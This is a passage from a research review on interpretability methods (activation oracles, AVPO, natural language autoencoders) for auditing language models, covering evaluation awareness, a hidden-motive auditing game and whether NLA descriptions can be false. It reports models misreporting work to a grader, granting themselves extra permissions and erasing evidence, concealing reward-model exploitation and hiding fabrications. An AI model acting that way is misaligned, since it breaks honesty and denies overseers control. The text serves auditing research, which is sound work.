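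Some earlier failures may have come from the scoring. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic. A constant bias toward "No" lowers all these probabilities but doesn't change their order, which is all that AUROC depends on. Scoring may not explain all of the difference between the two studies, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROCs for sycophancy, and their highest was 0.60.

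Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question about a Taboo word and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that an oracle makes every time, so it would not have caught the oracle that kept answering 10.

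Oracles have had mixed results in comparisons with text-only methods. An oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens gave better explanations of why Qwen3-8B was about to change course than Qwen3-8B itself gave after reading the full text. But when Bauer and colleagues trained a model with the same objective on the preceding text instead of activations, it did about as well as an oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence. If further tests confirm the result, an auditor could still use oracles to find which activation carries a piece of information, but otherwise wouldn't learn more from them than from a well-trained model that reads the transcript.

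### Blind spots

Besides giving answers with no basis in the activation, oracles can fail to report something that is there. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained an oracle on the activations of each version, which made it worse at naming that version's secret. For models that were trained only on the secret-word game and that would give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%.

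When one model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the oracle from the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle from the "moon" model did the opposite.

The information did reach the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own late-layer activations could still identify the secret word. Switching off the adapter in layers 18 to 23 made the right word more likely again, so training seems to have changed how the oracle turns this information into an answer.

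Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect in small models with a fondness for Italian food or military submarines, and suggest a simple reason. An activation for a prompt $x$ is roughly

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average activation and $\delta(x)$ is what this prompt changes. The answers in the training data depend on the prompt, so the oracle learns to use $\delta(x)$ and ignore $\mu$. If the model always has Italian food somewhere in its activations, this becomes part of the background that the oracle ignores.

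An oracle works best for auditing when researchers can train it on an earlier version of the model that lacks the harmful trait. But such a version may not exist if the trait arose gradually or during the model's first training on text. In all of these experiments, researchers had trained the traits in deliberately and strongly, so nobody knows how severe the blind spots are for traits that arise naturally.

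### Reconstructing the text before questioning it

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it may have misread the activation, or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, separates these steps. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. An auditor can read the reconstruction to see what the answer relied on.

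Zhao and colleagues first trained the inverter to reproduce the source text word for word. They then sampled eight reconstructions of each text and scored them on the general meaning, on details, and on names and numbers. Further training made the inverter more likely to write the better reconstructions and less likely to write the worse ones. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, questions about the source text gave these overall scores, where 1 is perfect:

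| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 |
| AVPO, before preference training | 0.458 |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 0.608 |

An inverter built on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from a different family, did slightly better still, at 0.624. Reading activations from another model family therefore seems possible with suitable training, although Li and colleagues had found that a verbalizer from another family got none of the currency questions right.

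The largest difference was in made-up details. Given activations from short medical summaries, the methods trained on questions invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, while AVPO did so in 10%. AVPO rarely gave the correct name either (3%), but it mostly left the name out. A question such as "What is the patient's name?" calls for a name, and the inverter isn't given the question. However, the extra training made the reconstructions repetitive and reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model scored with no text.

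AVPO is designed for text inversion, and its scores measure only how well it recovers the source text. It can show an auditor how much of the input an activation carries. Training discourages the inverter from including conclusions that the target model reached but the text doesn't state, because they would count as reconstruction errors.

### A marker for suspicion

Auditors would most like to ask a model whether it believes it is being tested. Models have become less likely to volunteer this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

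To get ground truth about when a model believes it is being evaluated, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. When told that it belonged to this family, the model wrote § in 99.7% of its answers to a standard set of exam questions and in 14.8% of its answers to ordinary users' messages. When also told that it was not being evaluated, it wrote the symbol less than 1% of the time on every dataset, so the symbol seems to depend on whether the model believes it is being tested.

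The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They used an oracle trained on the original Qwen, which had not learned the symbol, and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They also asked with the options reversed, since an oracle may favor the first one. The best version of the question had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts. Without oracle training, the same model reached 0.580 with its own best version, so the training added little. The best linear probe reached 0.661 and the best J-lens readout 0.717. These figures overstate the performance of all three methods, because each is the best of many variants. On one of the four sets, none of the methods did clearly better than chance.

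The symbol is an imperfect standard for scoring the oracle's answers. It appeared mostly where the original Qwen would have written that a prompt looked like a test question. It was slightly less common where Qwen would have suspected that someone was testing its intentions, the suspicion that matters most in a safety test. Donnelly and colleagues also got their best results from activations recorded just before the model began to reason, but the symbol appears only in the final answer. If the model became suspicious in between, an oracle that correctly reported no suspicion at the earlier point would be marked wrong.

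## Natural language autoencoders: from activation to text and back

An activation oracle can learn only from questions whose answers someone already knows, and it can use each question to help guess the answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor labels. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

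This is the back-translation that Wentworth considered for English and Korean, with activations as one of the languages. It doesn't need the missing parallel corpus, because researchers can measure how accurately an activation is reconstructed without knowing its correct description.

### How the round trip works

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a special token marking the vector's place. The researchers replace that token's starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.

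The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. This activation comes from a model reading about a state, so a final learned step converts it into the activation of a model in that state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant vector.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ a description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, then training tries to minimize the average of

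$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

over a large collection of activations. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, since a small change in its weights makes a small change in the vector it outputs. The verbalizer outputs words, and nobody can move a word slightly closer to the right answer, so it learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Suppose it writes two descriptions of the activation at the end of the bridge sentence. "A collapsed bridge, with another route to come" leads to an error of 0.24, and "a story with Russian names" leads to an error of 0.48. Training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely. The two models learn at the same time, so the reconstructor gets used to the verbalizer's way of writing.

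### Computing the score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the score then depends only on the reconstruction's direction, so NLAs, like oracles, discard an activation's length.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - R(z)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

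where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the spread of the activations, which is also the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average. If the spread is 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.24}{0.8} = 0.7$$

so the descriptions remove 70% of the error that guessing the average would leave. This doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in them are true.

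The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Others have had similar results on open models. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists 0.752 for a small Qwen model, measured on the kind of text used in training. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps of reinforcement learning. These scores aren't always comparable, because not everyone computes the baseline the same way. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* warns that one common alternative would raise its score by about ten points.

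Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions improved along with reconstruction, using five tasks with known answers, such as inferring traits of a user. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tasks can measure whether an NLA is improving but not whether it is needed.

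### Keeping the text readable

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the description. Two other parts of the training keep it in English.

The first is a warm start. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five pieces of information a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next. For a history of Korea cut off mid-title at "Annals of the Jos", the list included the need to finish the word "Joseon" and the formal style of a chronicle. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the number of texts at about 500,000. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the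 list. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activation, so its lists are a well-informed reader's guesses about a model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions are "deliberately" leading and must introduce some bias. Reinforcement learning then has to turn these guesses into descriptions of the activation itself.

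The second part is a penalty on drifting away from the warm start. In practice the verbalizer maximizes

$$-\log(\text{error}) - \beta\, D_{KL}(V \,\|\, V_{\text{start}})$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer's current distribution over possible descriptions, $V_{\text{start}}$ is its distribution after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs, here compares ways of writing. A description that the warm-started verbalizer would almost never have produced has to improve the reconstruction a great deal to be worth its cost. This discourages gibberish, and it may also discourage a true description of something that Opus 4.5 would not have thought of.

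### Earlier versions of the idea

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt described a similar system, called a Consistency Lens, in an unpublished 2023 proposal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the proposal, and Roger advised their project in its early stages.

Chalnev independently developed almost the same method in the post *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. It also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and uses a warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Chalnev applied it to Qwen3-8B and limited each description to 128 tokens. The verbalizer often described the general situation correctly but got the details wrong. For example, when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles.

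A description can be specific enough to identify an activation and still omit a result that the target model has just computed. In Chalnev's tests, the reconstruction was closest to the right activation, out of 1,000, 95.7% of the time. But on each of six classification tasks, a linear probe beat a language model that read the descriptions. After simple multiplications with two-digit answers, the description never contained the correct answer, although a probe on the same activations recovered the answer's first digit every time.

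Chalnev used LatentQA questions and the prediction of nearby tokens for the warm start, and suspects that this choice matters a lot. If the verbalizer begins by guessing the source text, the reconstructor learns to work from such guesses, and the round trip then rewards more of them. Beginning with descriptions should reinforce descriptions in the same way. The summaries by Opus 4.5 may therefore have a lasting influence on the text an NLA produces.

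### Carrots, rabbits and Russian

In one demonstration, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before Claude had started the next, the NLA described humorous verse about an animal and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit". The description also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Because NLAs can invent such details, the researchers read their output for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and look for independent evidence before relying on a claim.

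They found such evidence for a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted how often the descriptions named each language in five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The descriptions named the language that the model would use well before the switch, and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

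They therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a non-English prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The NLA was useful here because a keyword search probably wouldn't have suggested this explanation. The discovery supports the claim that something about Russian was present early on, but it doesn't establish that the model believed the user was Russian. A model trained on these examples could have learned to prepare an answer in Russian without representing anything about the user.

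### A wrong tool result

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. To study this, they gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and used this stored answer instead of the tool's.

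The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, the method used in the Dallas experiment. The graph showed features for "ends with 91" while the model was reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the earlier features contributed more. This matches the NLA's explanation of where the answer came from.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the position where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph can't confirm this reading because it traced only how the model chose between two numbers, not its attitude to reporting one of them.

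### Does Claude suspect a test?

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers when it believed it was being evaluated. Claude has no such marker, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They varied conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly.

For each conversation, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had a language model grade the descriptions. If any of the 50 descriptions clearly referred to a test, they counted the whole conversation as showing awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model grader on 97% of them. The researchers also counted how often the model mentioned a test in its own words.

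**Tests and real use.** The researchers compared how often the model counted as aware of being tested in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and in ordinary use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. In a sample of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, the model counted as aware in two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

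**Steering.** The researchers subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested, and used the difference as a steering vector. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. But they changed every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the result may mainly show that an NLA can detect an inserted concept, which even activation oracles do fairly well.

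Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results make it likely that the NLA picks up something that distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this may not be a belief about being tested, because a state representing only a prompt's artificial style would respond to the same changes in the same way.

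Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure is relative and not calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and the rule about 50 tokens is arbitrary. Suppose each description independently had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test. Then

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22$$

so 22% of conversations would count as aware. With 10 tokens per conversation, the figure would be about 5%. The measure can also come out too low. On a test that gives Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA found awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even the activations right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't produce descriptions that mentioned it.

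A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed at the time, and because a deceptive model may not answer honestly. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions because it sees only one activation.

### The auditing game

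Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

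The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search its training data, look up sparse autoencoder features or use an NLA. To win, its report had to establish that the model knew of its odd habits as documented biases of reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Another Claude model graded the reports, after two researchers had adjusted its instructions to match their own verdicts on 22 reports. The instructions gave credit for evidence from a model's internals, which an earlier version of the game had undervalued.

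Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found this behavior described as a known bias of reward models.

Auditors who could search all of the model's training data also did better with an NLA. But those who could search only the text from its first stage of training did well without one, and better than those with all of the data. They soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents. Auditors with all of the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked there instead.

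Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the game. The one used here had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents. This time, both the autoencoder and the NLA were trained on general text without those documents.

The comparison isn't quite equal, however, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation and so had the Oxford study in its own weights. When it mentioned reward models, it might have been reading the activation, or it might have recognized a chocolate recipe and recalled the study, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with invented facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. An auditor who wants to find the motive can use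 either source, but a win doesn't show that the motive was in the activation.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where researchers had previously found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the usual depth for the Claude NLAs, often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and would have to train another NLA for each new layer.

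### Describing the difference between two models

In the auditing game, the hidden motive came from extra training. An auditor who still has the model from before that training can have an NLA describe the difference between the two models' activations, as Karvonen and colleagues did with an oracle. Taking the difference cancels out whatever the two models have in common. If extra training changes the toy activation from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 5), the difference is (0, 0, 3), which is purely about bridges.

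An NLA never sees differences during training, so it isn't obvious that it can read them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, began with a test on single words, using four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They combined activations as in the classic analogy

$$h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman}) \approx h(\text{queen})$$

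and looked for the fourth word in the description. At the best position, between 80% and 87% of descriptions contained it, and almost none mentioned the word that the researchers had subtracted. "Woman" might suggest "queen" without any arithmetic, so they also looked only at analogies where the third word alone never produced the fourth. The combined vector still produced it 77% to 82% of the time.

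They then tested whether an NLA for the original model can read the activations of a retrained version. It usually could if the model was only lightly retrained, though the FVE fell considerably for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. It couldn't read the activations of a version of Qwen trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

For the main test, they gave Taboo models harmless prompts unrelated to the game. The secret word appeared in the descriptions of the differences for most of the models. The best positions for finding it were in the standard text that opens every conversation, before the user's message. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor can look for the secret without designing a prompt or letting the model answer. Some matches were weak evidence, though, because the NLAs produced "book" for nearly every model, including those with a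 different secret word. An auditor would notice this only by comparing several models.

Broader changes were harder to describe. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied three models whose training on one kind of bad advice had made them misbehave more generally. An AI agent tried to work out from each method's output what the training had been about. The table gives the average grades on a scale from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. In the last column, the agent could only talk to the models.

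| Training topic | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the topic only briefly. The agent mistook the repeated information about genre and format for the important part. This emphasis in the descriptions probably comes from the warm start, whose summaries focus on what a model needs to predict the next words. Rescaling causes another problem because it gives all differences the same length, so the verbalizer cannot distinguish a tiny difference from a huge one.

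More training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of descriptions that named a secret not used in training from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Researchers must know the right word to give the bonus, so this version no longer works without labels, which was what made NLAs attractive.

### Cost and later use

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. After training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would therefore take about five million, and they consider this impractical for longer conversations.

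Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs in several audits, which it describes in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that forbade a programming feature called a macro. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead the grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions two more cases. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the NLA described as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

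Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging neighboring activations and describing the average. With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token conversation needs 625 descriptions instead of 10,000. Whether averaging loses information depends on how widely the model spreads it across positions. Secret words in the Taboo models appeared mostly at one position, so averaging diluted them. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up facts with a broken tool and made them up without disclosing it. Signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the made-up passage, so wider windows made them easier to find until the window extended past the passage.

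They also asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. This comes close to what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which prompting the model can't obtain. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions. The text therefore contained clues that Qwen missed, and the verbalizer may have worked out some of the answers itself.

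Longer training didn't always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 steps, and some, such as those for naming secret words, kept improving for most of the 500 steps. But the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and how the model had solved a math problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so the verbalizer gradually replaces them with others that contribute more.

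## Whether accurate reconstruction makes the text true

In 2022, four years before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs, Paul Bricman proposed training a model to translate its internal representations into English and back, so that people could read the English. He also described how this could go wrong. Suppose the translator into English writes "blue" whenever the model represents red and "red" whenever it represents blue, and the translator back into representations makes the same swap. When the model represents a red flower, the first translator writes "a blue flower" and the second turns those words back into the representation of a red flower, so the representation is reconstructed perfectly even though the text is false.

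The same thing could happen in any NLA. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $s$ the operation that exchanges the two words in a text. Exchanging them twice restores the original text, so for every activation $h$

$$R\big(s(s(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

If the verbalizer writes $s(V(h))$ and the reconstructor applies $s$ to the text before reading it, the new pair therefore has exactly the same FVE as the original pair. The argument also works for phrases, such as "suspects a test" and "trusts the user".

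Detecting the swap requires a fact from outside the round trip, and the input is the easiest one to use. If the model has just read "the rose was red" and the description mentions a blue rose, something is wrong. This check doesn't help when the description attributes thoughts to the model that the input doesn't state.

Ordinary English usage also provides evidence about whether the text is true. Bricman pointed out that red and blue flowers have different associations, so a code that swapped the two words would produce odd descriptions of romantic gifts. A false code that sounded natural in every context might have to match the model's concepts so closely that it would hardly be false. This argument is more reassuring for colors, which have many associations, than for a claim like "the model suspects a test", which reads naturally whether or not it is true.

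A researcher can also intervene on the model. They change "blue" to "red" in a description, have the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and add the difference (red minus blue) to the model's own activation. The model should then produce more text about red things if the translators use the two words in their usual sense, and more about blue things if they swap the meanings.

NLA training does have one outside link to what the text says, because Claude writes the warm-start descriptions from the text itself. If the text mentions a red rose, Claude writes "red". The warm start, not the reconstruction score, therefore makes an accidental swap unlikely.

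### Starting from false descriptions

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested what happens when NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B get a bad warm start. They first added the same sentence to every starting description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. They then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. By the end of training, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither praised it. Descriptions can't exceed 150 tokens, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill.

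In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the NLAs were trained, another Claude model checked their claims about 1,000 new texts.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
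| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor may mostly need the last word of the text, which Claude almost always quoted correctly even when told to write only falsehoods. An NLA they trained to write only the final paragraph, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements may vary with the text in some regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode, a messier version of Bricman's swap.

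These NLAs were for one small, older model and were trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE, 0.61, but a much larger share of its claims are true.

### Tests for a hidden code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for another kind of code, in which a description carries information apart from its ordinary meaning. A verbalizer might, for example, use the order of its paragraphs as a signal. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. FVE would have fallen much more if the reconstructor had relied on a code that depended on exact wording or order.

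Bricman's swap would probably pass all three tests. A paraphrase of "a blue flower" is still about something blue, and a reconstructor that decodes "blue" as red would probably decode the French "bleue" the same way. Passing the tests is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the words, but the text can still be false.

Shortening each description to two or three sentences also lowered FVE substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make the description coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, since both changes remove information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, so the drop after removing contradictions might mean that some false claims were improving the reconstruction, although the rewriting may also have removed true claims.

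A verbalizer can also score well without any code by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They ran this test because one of their experimental NLAs, which reads 12 neighboring activations at once, tended to copy. Its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Its FVE was about 0.8, so it conveyed more than those 12 tokens. But you couldn't tell from an FVE of 0.64 whether a description contained anything except the last words the model read.

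### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how often descriptions are wrong by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and checked each one against the text, though it made occasional mistakes. By Zhang and Turner's figures, claims about the theme were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details, such as quotations, 24%. False claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA might name a Korean source that the passage doesn't mention.

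The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several positions were also more often true. Repetition is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, but neighboring activations have much in common, so a verbalizer could misread them all in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim did more damage if it was related to the text. The results for individual texts were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any particular claim.

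A false claim can improve the reconstruction. The earlier toy activation, (3, 1, 2), represents a collapsed bridge and people with Russian names. From "a bridge has collapsed", the reconstructor builds (2, 2, 2), which has a squared error of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Suppose the verbalizer adds "the people have Polish names". If the reconstructor represents Polish names as (0.8, −0.8, 0), close to the direction for Russian ones, the reconstruction becomes (2.8, 1.2, 2) and the error falls to 0.08. Training would reward the verbalizer for adding this false claim. "The people have Russian names" would reduce the error further, but training can reward that claim only if the verbalizer generates it.

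The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs trained, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. Results on open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three open models and had another language model check the claims against the source text. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which rose with FVE during training (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims, because anything that changes steadily over training would correlate with FVE.

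The descriptions also became more informative. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims lacked support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that read only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader would still learn that the text revealed someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the right one.

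Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported whenever the input text doesn't state or imply it. A correct report of something the model had worked out for itself could therefore count as a confabulation. Their figures, like those for Claude, measure how well descriptions match the input, not how often a verbalizer is right about what the model believes or intends.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

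Šekrst and Geld argue that no reconstruction score could measure whether a description of an activation is true. A good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recover the activation, which they call sufficiency.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two parts. The first part identifies a state by the apologetic words it is active on, such as "sorry". The second characterizes the state as the model's decision to phrase bad news more gently. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second would not affect the score. Replacing the second with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness's description can be good enough to pick out a suspect and still be wrong about what the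 suspect did.

They think the deletion results support their view. They argue that if the score tracked truth, all false claims would do equally badly, but false claims close to the subject of the text helped more than unrelated ones. This standard seems too strict, because a false claim close to the subject is often partly true. For example, a claim that confuses Russian names with Polish ones still correctly implies that the names are Slavic. Claims about content that are close to the truth may often be close in activation space too. The argument is stronger for claims about what a state does or what attitude the model has, but the deletion test didn't include any of these.

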